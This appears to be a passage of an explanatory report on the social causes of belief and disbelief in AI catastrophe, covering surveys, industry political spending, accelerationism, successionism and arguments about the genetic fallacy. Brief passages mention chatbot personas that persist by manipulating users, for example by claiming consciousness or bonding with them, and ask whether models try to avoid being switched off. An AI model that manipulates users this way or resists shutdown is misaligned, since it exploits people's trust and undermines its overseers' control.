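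Researchers' timetables changed far more than their estimates of the risk. In 2022 their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. Researchers evidently noticed what was happening in AI, but the typical researcher did not conclude that it had become more dangerous or adopt the worries of the AI safety community, which was growing fast during those years.

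A stable median can hide changes in opinion, however. When AI Impacts asked more than 1,300 researchers in 2023 about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median was again 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave much higher numbers. That minority could grow a lot without moving the median. Many people probably also say "5 per cent" when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". And each survey questioned different people in a fast-growing field, so a stable median doesn't show that individuals kept the same opinion.

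Public opinion made one sudden shift, in the months after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after the release. It had reached 52 per cent by August 2023 and was still about 50 per cent in 2024 and 2025.

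Contact with worried people can't explain a jump of that size. Fourteen per cent of American adults is more than 30 million people, and the AI safety community had perhaps a thousand full-time staff worldwide. The effects of events and media coverage are harder to separate from each other. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Hinton left Google, and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Journalists reported all of this, and millions of people tried ChatGPT themselves.

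AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, but the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about it did not rise. This is weak evidence that people were responding to the novelty of the subject, or to the burst of warnings, more than to changes in what AI could do. Pew's question covers every worry about AI, from job losses to faked videos, so it is a poor measure of belief in catastrophe. In a July 2023 poll of American voters, 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but people can easily agree with a statement read to them without much conviction.

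Hinton and Bengio are the best-known people to have changed their minds, and both explained why. Hinton accepted part of the argument long before he started to worry in public. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he didn't expect machines more intelligent than people before 2070. By 2023 he thought they might be much closer. He had come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains in some respects, because large language models have only about a hundredth as many connections as a brain but store far more knowledge than any person has. Many copies of a model can also learn different things and share all of it at once, which people cannot do.

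Bengio gave a similar reason. After using ChatGPT, he moved his estimate of when AI would match human abilities from several decades away, or even a century, to between five and twenty years. He had known the arguments about catastrophe for some time, but he later thought he had avoided taking them seriously partly because he wanted to feel good about his life's work. If he is right, a personal motive explains his earlier lack of concern better than his later worry.

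Hinton and Bengio each became concerned after an event in AI, and neither needed new friends or a job in AI safety to change his mind. These are their own accounts, and like religious converts, they may remember their reasons as tidier than they were. They have also known each other for decades, so their accounts aren't independent. But LeCun has known them both just as long. He worked under Hinton in the 1980s and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with them. He saw the same models at the same time, and he still thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced.

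## What social forces act on sceptics and accelerationists?

LeCun ran AI research at Meta for years, and someone worried about AI could attribute his lack of worry to his salary. But Hinton spent a decade at Google and came to the opposite conclusion, so working for a technology company doesn't determine what a person thinks. Anyone who explains LeCun's view by his job would have to show that he would think differently without it. A critic who explains a worried researcher's view by her friends needs the same kind of evidence.

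### An early list of causes

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), published before ChatGPT was released, proposes several social causes of scepticism. Some people comment on AI safety without any training in it, and others are experts in a different branch of AI but don't know about safety. Members of sceptics' societies are used to doubting everything. Some critics have read little of the safety literature or have met only its weaker arguments. Researchers and executives have careers, reputations and shares that depend on AI, and Yampolskiy compares them to the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe. He also cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that people may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth.

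The catalogue contains little evidence that these causes are at work. Yampolskiy cites one web page for the claim that people who doubt evolution are more likely to doubt AI risk. He adapts his definition of "AI risk denial" from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial, so it means unwarranted doubt about a scientific consensus. But he mainly means the consensus of the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are worried about AI. By the same method, any group that people join because they share a belief could call everyone who doubts it a denier. He concedes that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, since nobody can yet test such a system.

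The catalogue is more useful as a historical record. Yampolskiy quotes a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, set up in 2009. Its experts were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. So scepticism, like worry about AI, is older than the current investment in AI. Yampolskiy also lists insults that sceptics had used by 2021, including "crypto-religious".

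### Jobs and opinions

Conflict of interest is the easiest of these causes to look for, because researchers can compare people with different employers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Those who worked for companies were more likely than the rest to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Almost none of the company researchers named environmental damage as their biggest worry, compared with 2 per cent of researchers at universities and research organisations. One would expect both results if people play down the harms their employers might cause.

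Other answers fit that explanation less well. Company researchers were more likely to name hype (7 per cent against 4) or job losses (9 per cent against 7) as their biggest worry. Similar shares in every sector thought that most people don't understand AI's potential risks. Fewer than 8 per cent of the people invited took part, so the sample may not represent either group well.

In Field's smaller survey, participants in industry agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. The industry averages are consistent with a group of only about 14 people, and a gap of 0.3 could easily arise by chance in a group that small. The industry participants also agreed slightly less than academics that safety work slows progress and wastes time, which would be surprising if they were defending their salaries.

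Safety researchers averaged 1.57, far below both. The strongest link between job and opinion in Field's data is therefore among people whose jobs depend on the danger being real, though there seem to have been only about seven of them. Anyone who takes the industry figure as proof of bias would have to draw a stronger conclusion about the safety researchers. Both results are probably due in part to people looking for work that suits what they already think.

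Researchers could test whether company salaries reduce worry about AI, or whether less worried people choose company jobs, by following the same people as they move between universities and companies. The most informative cases would be people laid off in company cuts, since they didn't leave because they had changed their minds. If they grew more worried about AI over the next year than colleagues who kept their jobs, the salary had probably been reducing their worry.

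### Money in elections

The AI industry's political spending is easier to measure than its effect on people's beliefs. In August 2025, Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums), started raising money for the 2026 US midterm elections. It wants light regulation of AI, under national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) adds that Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, and that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests.

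A rival network, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

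Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, ended up spending more than Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports totals of more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. A tracker that covers only House and Senate races gives a lower combined total of $79 million.

The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that the advertising made voters less worried about AI.

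Much of the advertising wasn't about AI. Leading the Future planned to run advertisements on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, in some cases without mentioning AI. An advertisement about immigration may help elect someone who will vote against AI regulation, but it gives nobody a reason to doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. The spending might still affect what politicians say. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide to keep quiet about AI, whatever she privately thinks.

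The spending shows how much the donors have at stake, but it can't show whether Andreessen's optimism about AI led to his investments or came from them. The same goes for Amodei, who says he is worried about AI and whose company sells it.

### The price of sounding alarmed

A researcher who warns about extinction may lose the respect of colleagues or make it harder for the whole field to get grants. Yampolskiy reports that after a paper appeared on how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted its writers because they feared for the future funding of AI research. Krueger's remark that most academics long dismissed alignment work as "very fringe" also suggests social pressure against such warnings.

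These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with the survey results. Researchers risk little by answering a questionnaire, and the typical respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That isn't negligible, so the field may have sounded more sceptical in public than its members were in private. Social pressure could explain the difference, but so could the fact that most researchers work on something else and have no occasion to bring the subject up.

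An experiment could directly measure the social pressure on AI scientists not to sound alarmed. Researchers could ask them for a probability of catastrophe and tell a random half that their answers will appear with their names. If the named half gave lower numbers, that pressure would evidently still exist. The same experiment at an AI safety organisation might find that people give higher numbers when their colleagues can see them. Hinton's Nobel prize and large audience have probably made worry more respectable since 2023, so the results might differ a lot from what they would have been ten years ago.

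### Rival fields

Researchers who study AI's present harms compete with AI safety for attention and, to some extent, money. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, machine learning researcher Tim van Erven calls vague talk of extinction "a smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replies that it is worth having at least one survey on whether researchers take the risk seriously. Her group has received money from an effective altruist fund, according to the article.

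Each camp's survey questions suit its own field. AI Impacts asks how likely extinction is. O'Donovan and colleagues, from a university department that studies science and society, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and found that only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk. O'Donovan's team concludes that policymakers should deal with harms the public already worries about instead of speculating about future ones. The 3 per cent figure is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

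Rivalry might therefore explain which question a team asks and which result it emphasises. It is harder to show that rivalry makes anyone disbelieve in the danger. The complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms also has little support so far, since Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not consistently reduce people's concern about those harms.

### Accelerationism as a movement

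Accelerationists share many of the social features that critics point to in the AI safety community. Supporters put "e/acc" after their names on social media. They have a founding text by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, and a manifesto by Andreessen that ends with a list of "patron saints".

The founding text of e/acc argues from physics that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more entropy, and says the movement aims to help this process along. Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that people should help. Forest fires also release energy and increase entropy, but few people think that is a reason to start them. Someone who finds the founding text's argument convincing may have been looking for a grand purpose, like the mathematician who once wanted AI safety work to have cosmic significance.

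But slogans, heroes and bad arguments show only that accelerationism resembles other movements. Many people who want AI developed faster have never read the founding text, and think that cheaper medicine or higher wages are worth some risk. No published study seems to have followed accelerationists as Ahmed and her co-authors followed the AI safety community, or asked whether they made friends in the movement before they agreed with it. The evidence consists of the movement's own writings, so it is about as strong as the evidence that fear of AI resembles the Book of Revelation.

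### Relief from an uncomfortable thought

It is uncomfortable to build AI while knowing the arguments that it could kill everyone. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) predicts that this discomfort will help spread successionism, which accepts or welcomes humanity's replacement by AI.

Kulveit relies on a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense, and people keep ideas that make the predictions more accurate. Some ideas do this by describing the world well, such as the idea that certain dark clouds mean rain. Others reduce the strain between two conflicting beliefs, which an idea can do without being true.

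Kulveit describes five sources of strain. People who build AI want to think of themselves as good, yet they are speeding up something they have heard could be catastrophic. The prospect of machines surpassing human skill and creativity is sad. Extinction is horrible to think about. People want to be on the winning side of history. Several centuries of experience suggest that technology makes life better, which conflicts with the warnings. He expects the strain to be strongest among people who know those developing the most advanced AI, and to grow as artificial general intelligence gets closer.

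All of it would ease if these people believed they were heroes, on the right side of history and heading for a good future. Such a belief can arise without anyone designing it, because people keep recombining the ideas around them and repeat the ones that bring relief.

Kulveit thinks the ideas people could use to justify AI replacing humanity are already available. One is a contemptuous view of humans as cruel or stupid apes. Another is the moral argument against favouring one's own species, which makes a preference for humanity look like prejudice. Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and children normally inherit from their parents. Other writers present the replacement as inevitable, so that the only choice is who brings it about. Kulveit also finds echoes of Nietzsche and of the Italian Futurists, who celebrated speed and power. An engineer who combined a few of these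 ideas could conclude that his work was producing humanity's rightful heirs, and so come to see the catastrophe he had feared as an achievement.

Chatbots might also help to spread such ideas. Without moderation, the personas that last are those that get people to look after them, for instance by claiming to be conscious or bonding with a user. AI companies work against this because they want assistants that seem harmless, and they often instruct their chatbots to deny being conscious. Kulveit expects chatbots to spread mostly milder ideas, such as partnership between humans and AI, and considers the overall effect unclear.

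Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but his explanation is meant to work whether or not he is right about that. His article offers no measurements, so it doesn't show how many successionists there are, whether they felt this strain before they adopted the view, or whether they felt better afterwards.

The explanation also covers too many outcomes. Kulveit says people can relieve the same strain by deciding that the risk is low, that it is better if "the good guys" build the technology first, or that safety work requires being close to it. A worried Anthropic employee might say either of the last two. So the same strain could produce a successionist, a sceptic or a safety researcher at an AI company, and the theory doesn't predict which of these a person will become. One of Kulveit's examples also fits poorly. He quotes Andreessen's manifesto for its Futurist language, but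 Andreessen writes there that people "will always be the masters of technology", which is close to the opposite of successionism.

In a survey of researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51 per cent thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. This group was much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, as Kulveit's account would predict. But they were also more likely to say that existential risk or alignment worried them most (5 per cent against 1 per cent of those who didn't think it inevitable). If a belief in inevitability mainly soothed people, those who held it should worry less. A simpler reading is that people who expect artificial general intelligence take both its benefits and its dangers more seriously.

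Bengio is one good witness for the more general idea that disbelief is comforting, because he suspects that it once comforted him. But he said so after changing his mind, and people who have changed their minds often find reasons for having been wrong. Fear can also be comforting, as Valentine's account of using it like a drug suggests.

Baum thinks people become more open to threatening information once they feel secure about their own worth. His version of the idea would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of AI engineers to write about something they are proud of before everyone reads an argument about AI catastrophe. If that half became more worried than the rest, wounded pride was part of why engineers resisted the argument. The experiment should also include a weak argument, in case feeling secure makes people easier to persuade in general.

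### Party loyalty

In many countries, people's views on climate change follow their party. Views on AI could come to do the same, but in the United States they had not by 2025. Pew found that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, as reported in *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*, from the conservative outlet Blaze Media. About a tenth of each party were more excited than concerned.

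This could be changing. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats who won in November 2026 by campaigning against data centres and the AI industry, and reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Voters who learn that the opposing party is friendly with the AI industry may start to distrust AI for that reason alone, and that party's own voters may start to defend it.

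The election is poor evidence of whether party loyalty affects concern about AI catastrophe. Democrats did well across the country, and most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. Repeated polls that asked specifically about catastrophe would be more useful. If the levels of concern among Republicans and Democrats with the same knowledge of AI diverged after their leaders took sides, party loyalty would be the likely cause. It could make Democrats more worried as easily as it could make Republicans less worried.

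### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics think the AI companies are the source of the fear. Ball argues in Prospect that the companies have set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us. The myth attributes AI's danger to its inventors' genius, so warnings about the danger flatter them. He adds that they now seem to believe the myth, so he isn't quite accusing them of lying. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, thinks the warnings conceal a reactionary political project, and asks why companies that expect extinction don't shut their systems down.

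AI companies could profit from warning that their products are dangerous, though no published study seems to have measured whether such warnings attract investment, or whether companies issue them for that purpose. An investor who hears that a product might overpower humanity may conclude that it can handle ordinary work, such as answering customers' emails. A lawmaker who hears the same warning may invite the company to help write the rules, and smaller rivals may then be unable to afford to follow them.

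The worry is older than the AI companies, which have at most amplified it. Turing and Wiener expressed it decades earlier, and Ball mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out the year before OpenAI was founded. OpenAI did accept some loss when it paused part of its training work in 2026 over safety problems. The pause is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but a short one does little harm to a company that expects to go on building, and it may protect the company from lawsuits and bad publicity.

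Some of AI's richest investors spent money on elections to defeat politicians who wanted to act on the warnings, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the industry uses fear to sell AI. A spokesman for their network told the Los Angeles Times that it opposed "extreme ideological gatekeepers". The accusation fits Anthropic better, because it sells AI and also pays for a campaign to regulate it, although Anthropic would have to obey those rules too.

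If the warnings were meant as advertising to the public, they failed. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan, and two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and systems that may "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Investors might react differently from voters.

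A company could answer Wallens that if it stopped alone, its rivals would carry on with less care. This "good guys" argument from Kulveit's list may be correct, and it is also very convenient for anyone who wants to keep building.

### How well supported is each explanation?

The table grades each explanation by how well the evidence shows that it affects belief. The last column compares it with the most similar explanation for concern about AI.

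| Explanation | Best evidence | Grade | Compared with evidence about the concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and investment | Company researchers more often say the public worries too much | Partly supported | Similar, since safety researchers' views also go with their jobs |
| Professional cost of alarm | Anecdotes, and private estimates above zero | Partly supported | Similar, since pressure to agree in AI safety also rests on anecdotes |
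| Rivalry between fields | Public disputes, and surveys that suit each side | Conjecture | Similar |
| Accelerationism as a movement | Its own slogans and manifestos | Conjecture | Weaker, since researchers have studied the AI safety community |
| Successionism as relief | Kulveit's argument and selected quotations | Conjecture | Weaker, since a few concerned people have described such a need in themselves |
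| Comfort of disbelief | Bengio's account of himself | Conjecture | Similar |
| Party loyalty | Pew found almost no gap in 2025 | Measured, with little effect on general concern | Similar, since the same poll covers both |
| Warnings as advertising | The companies' possible motives | Conjecture | This is itself an explanation of concern, and weaker than those based on recruitment |

The AI safety community is easier to study than its opponents because it has courses, forums and a list of funders, and its members write at length about their own doubts. Most people who don't believe in AI catastrophe never joined a group or needed to be recruited to that view. An engineer who heard the argument once, found it far-fetched and went back to work leaves almost no record, so researchers know very little about whether she weighed the evidence, copied her colleagues or just didn't want to think about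 it.

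## Does a social cause count against a belief, and must both sides face the same test?

If researchers proved that most people who worry about AI catastrophe had picked up the worry from friends, it would not follow that AI is safe. Philosophers call that inference the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a bad source of chemistry, but experiments that don't depend on his dream have shown that benzene molecules are rings.

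### Ezekiel Bulver

The writer C. S. Lewis invented a character, Ezekiel Bulver, to mock a common form of this mistake. In the story, quoted by Worldview Bulletin, five-year-old Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realises that he will never need to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how the error arose.

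Lewis called this habit Bulverism in an essay that Lewisiana, a reference site on his work, dates to 1941. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), he compares judging a belief to checking a sum. The only way to check the answer is to work through the sum, and speculating about what the other person wanted the answer to be doesn't help. If the sum is wrong, it may then be interesting to ask why, but Bulver's father was right about triangles, so there was no error to explain.

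Andreessen's remark that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" is close to Bulverism, and so is the reply that Meta paid LeCun. But people can check Andreessen's argument that code isn't alive, and whether it succeeds doesn't depend on anyone's salary.

Lewis accepted that every belief has causes, but he thought some of those causes were also reasons. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's complaint that the Bulverist allows the other man only causes and keeps the reasons for himself. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher White gives an everyday example of such a cause. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also good evidence for it.

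Lewis's advice works best when someone can work out the answer. Nobody can do that yet for AI catastrophe, and people who have spent years on the question still disagree. A reader with one free evening has to rely partly on other people's judgement. An argument can be judged by its steps, whoever makes it, but a probability given without an argument is only as reliable as the way the person arrived at it. When Hubinger gives a figure above 10 per cent, or a superforecaster gives one far below 1 per cent, it is therefore reasonable to ask where the belief came from.

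### When an origin is a reason for doubt

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction is between sentences true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences true because of how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

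A student today could have the same experience with AI. Suppose a safety club and a start-up club meet on the same evening, and she goes to the safety club because its room is nearer. Two years later, she is concerned about AI catastrophe. Most people who went to the start-up club have become accelerationists, though both groups have read mostly the same things.

Cohen's case is the starting point for Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, who asks when such a discovery should change someone's mind. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought it never should. If the evidence supports what you believe, you can simply count yourself lucky that your upbringing led you to it. Vavova replies that this would allow people to ignore even the most damning evidence of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, although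 the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. (The capital is Augusta.)

Her main example is an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that hidden images primed half the participants to read the data this way, and that everyone in that half came out convinced. They can't tell you which half you were in.

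You can't assume that pet therapy works in order to conclude that you weren't primed, because the letter gives you reason to doubt that it works. The experimenter, however, may go on trusting her own reading of the data. Someone may once have primed her too, but she has no particular reason to think so, whereas you have been told there is about a 50 per cent chance that you were primed.

Vavova uses 50 per cent for simplicity, and the true figure could well be higher. If the data convinced all of 50 primed people but only 25 of 50 unprimed people, then two thirds of the convinced people (50 of 75) had been primed. The same arithmetic applies to a course on AI, whether the teachers are worried or dismissive. If the course would convince nearly everyone however weak its arguments were, then your being convinced is little evidence that the arguments are strong.

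Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. By "mistaken" she means having a false belief or being overconfident, irrational or unreliable. For the reason to be independent, people must set aside the belief and the arguments for it when they judge how likely they are to be mistaken.

By this rule, Cohen probably should have worried. He thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers. If there is a correct answer about the distinction, one of them was leading its students to the wrong answer, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova then imagines that the leading opponent of the distinction at Harvard, W. V. Quine, was a charismatic speaker, while A. J. Ayer at Oxford was a bore. If Cohen had known this, he would have had a reason to think Harvard students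 were more likely to be following a guru, and he could have kept his belief.

The student can't defend her club by saying that AI really is dangerous. If her club made everyone read the best essays on the other side and the start-up club didn't, she could point to that. An accelerationist could point out that people in the start-up club build AI systems every day and see how often they fail. If neither club has any such advantage, members of both should become less sure of their opinions, but that isn't a reason to swap them.

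White thinks cases like Cohen's are really about disagreement. According to Vavova, he holds that Cohen should be troubled because equally intelligent people think he is wrong, and that the story about Oxford adds nothing to this. If so, learning that a researcher got her view of AI from her housemates shouldn't matter much to anyone who already knows that Hinton and LeCun disagree. Vavova answers that an evil dictator might brainwash everybody into the same belief. Nobody would disagree, but anyone who discovered the brainwashing would have good reason to doubt the belief. That seems right, so a belief's history can matter even when everyone shares it.

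### What ten believers are worth

Most people are more likely to discover that the people they trusted had copied one another than that a hypnotist had caused their belief. Suppose you start by giving AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. You then meet ten people who are worried about it, each with independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5. Together, their evidence raises the odds about 58-fold, to roughly 6.4 to 1, or a chance of about 86 per cent.

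Then you find out that nine of the ten had no evidence of their own and copied the first. You now have only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 1.5 to 9, and the chance is about 14 per cent.

The calculation works the same way for sceptics. If you start again from 10 per cent and meet ten sceptics, each with independent evidence that divides the odds by 1.5, your estimate falls to about 0.2 per cent. If nine of them only copied the first, it falls to about 7 per cent.

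When you learn that believers copied one another, their number counts for much less. Your estimate drops from 86 to 14 per cent, but not below the 10 per cent you started with, because copying a belief doesn't make it false. Likewise, learning that sceptics copied one another raises your estimate from 0.2 to 7 per cent but gives you no reason to go above 10. Both estimates end up close to where you started, so you have to look at the arguments.

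Copying is often partial. If each of the nine had read the first person's argument quickly and would have spoken up about an obvious mistake, each agreement might be worth a factor of 1.1, and your estimate would be about 28 per cent.

It also matters what the copiers thought privately. Suppose all nine had looked at the evidence and found that it pointed against the danger as strongly as the first person's pointed towards it, but went along with the first person anyway, as people do in an information cascade. If you knew this, you would have one piece of evidence for the danger and nine against, and your estimate would fall to about 0.4 per cent because of their doubts, not their copying. So a critic who shows that people in a group copied one another would learn much more by asking each of them in private what they made of the arguments.

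The starting figure of 10 per cent is in dispute. Someone who starts at 0.1 per cent would rise to about 5.5 per cent after meeting ten independent believers, then fall to about 0.15 per cent on learning that nine had copied. People who agreed about who copied whom could still disagree as much as they did before they met any believers.

### Bloor and Laudan on what needs explaining

Sociologists of science have argued since the 1970s about whether true and false beliefs need the same kind of explanation. In his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, the sociologist David Bloor set out four rules for explaining beliefs, which Iseda summarises in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*. Under these rules, sociologists should look for what causes people to believe things. They should explain true and rational beliefs as well as false and irrational ones. They should use the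 same types of cause for both, which is called the symmetry principle. They should also be willing to explain sociology itself in this way.

Bloor wrote that other causes of belief would naturally work together with social ones. A sociologist who follows his rules can therefore say that doctors came to believe asbestos was dangerous partly because workers died, as long as she also asks what the people who denied the danger had seen.

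The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that a belief needs a social explanation only when its rational merits are not enough to explain it. He called this the arationality assumption. If one child says that seven times eight is 56 and another says 54, we don't usually ask about the first child's upbringing, because she worked out the answer. We look for a distraction or a bad teacher only for the child who got it wrong.

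*Truth, rationality and the sociology of science* (1984) argues that Laudan's case for the assumption is unsound and that the assumption has absurd consequences. Fehér (1996), in *Bad Arguments Against a Good Case*, argues that Laudan's attempt to refute the symmetry principle fails because his reasoning is fallacious.

One weakness of Laudan's position is that social causes often explain why people reason well. After the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, the United States passed a law in 1962 that required companies to show, with controlled trials, that new drugs worked. Many doctors now have true beliefs about medicines partly because that law, a social cause, makes people collect good evidence. If we used social causes to explain only the doctors' mistakes, we would miss one reason they make fewer of them.

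Laudan's rule is also hard to use in an unsettled argument. Under it, people first work out which beliefs are rational and then look for social causes of the others. Accelerationists and people worried about AI will each study the other side's motives and think they have followed the rule correctly. Lewis's advice has the same difficulty when neither side can prove the other wrong. Bloor's rule is more useful here because people can follow it before they agree on who is right. Some critics think his programme leads to relativism, the view that truth depends on who is judging, but someone can ask the same questions about both camps and still think one is right.

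### What happens when only one camp is studied

The odds example shows how much a one-sided inquiry can distort an estimate. Suppose you start at 10 per cent and meet ten believers and ten sceptics, and in each group nine people copied the first. If you find out about the copying in only one group, you will give too much weight to the other group's view.

| Whose copying you discover | Believers you count as independent | Sceptics you count as independent | Your estimate |
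|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Only the believers' | 1 | 10 | 0.3% |
| Only the sceptics' | 10 | 1 | 81% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The two groups are exactly alike, but an investigator who looks for copying in only one of them will end up almost sure that group is wrong, even if she says nothing false about anyone. In this example she would have done better to ignore copying altogether, because her mistakes about the two groups would have cancelled out.

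The AI safety community is much easier to study than its opponents, so researchers will keep finding more social causes of belief among concerned people, even if sceptics have just as many. This could mislead anyone who reads about AI.

Readers raised a similar objection in the comments on Kulveit's article about successionism. Kulveit thinks the view spreads because it relieves the discomfort of building something dangerous. One reader pointed out that since he rejects successionism, he would naturally prefer an explanation that leaves out people's reasons for holding it. The same reader thought one could tell a similar story about fear of AI, and mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of its appeal is the feeling of having a secret and very important insight. Another complained that almost everyone interested in how ideas spread hopes for a scientific reason why their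 opponents are wrong, and has little use for experiments that might prove their own theory false.

A third reader applied the explanation to himself and wondered whether a very high estimate of the risk might be the comfortable belief. Further bad news hurts less when things already look hopeless, and thinking that your own failures won't decide the outcome is a relief.

Kulveit replied that he wasn't explaining every belief in this way. He said many ideas spread because they are useful, such as stopping at a red light. He had picked successionism because it doesn't help anyone predict or build anything, and because very few philosophers endorse it. He wrote that ethics and forecasts of the far future are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. But he agreed that the ideas around AI risk are also "somewhat strange and interesting". He said he had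 notes on them, though nothing close to a draft, and thought others such as Valentine had already covered them for that audience. He also accepted that he could have used several examples instead of one.

This was a fair concession, and it follows from his own reasoning. If people can find impressive reasons for almost any view about the far future, that is a problem for forecasts of catastrophe as well as for successionism. It is less of a problem for the parts of the argument that people can test now, such as whether current models try to avoid being switched off.

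Kulveit also remarked that, in his experience, explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost whatever the ideology is. If he is right, social explanations weaken true and false beliefs equally. A reader who stops worrying about AI after reading that the worry is like a religion may have been swayed by something no more reliable as a guide to the truth than the friends who first made her worry. The same goes for someone who gives up accelerationism after reading about Andreessen's investments.

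### The same questions can have different answers

Applying the same test to both sides can leave one more suspect than the other. In the mid-twentieth century, someone could have asked who paid tobacco company scientists and independent epidemiologists, and what would happen to each group if it changed its mind. The company scientists had much more to lose by admitting that smoking causes cancer.

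The pressures on the two sides of the AI dispute may also differ. Money may well do more to keep sceptics from changing their minds, and friendship may do more among concerned people. Nobody has measured these pressures well enough to say which is stronger.

One side may also have more independent evidence. If you start again from 10 per cent, and only one of the ten believers but five of the ten sceptics worked things out for themselves, your estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. If those numbers are reversed, it should rise to about 36 per cent. Treating the two groups as equal would wrongly leave you at 10 per cent in both cases.

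### Does any belief survive?

If a social cause were always a reason to doubt a belief, we would have to doubt nearly everything we believe. People know their own date of birth, for example, only because others told them. The reader who compared successionism with fear of AI made a similar point, arguing that if Kulveit explained people's views almost entirely by their need to reduce discomfort, the same approach could undermine nearly every belief.

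The reader appealed to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it was formed in a way that usually leads to the truth. Parents and birth certificates are usually right about dates of birth, so a person's belief about their own date of birth is justified even though it is entirely second-hand. Belief in horoscopes is also second-hand, but horoscopes predict people's lives no better than chance, so learning where that belief came from ought to weaken it.

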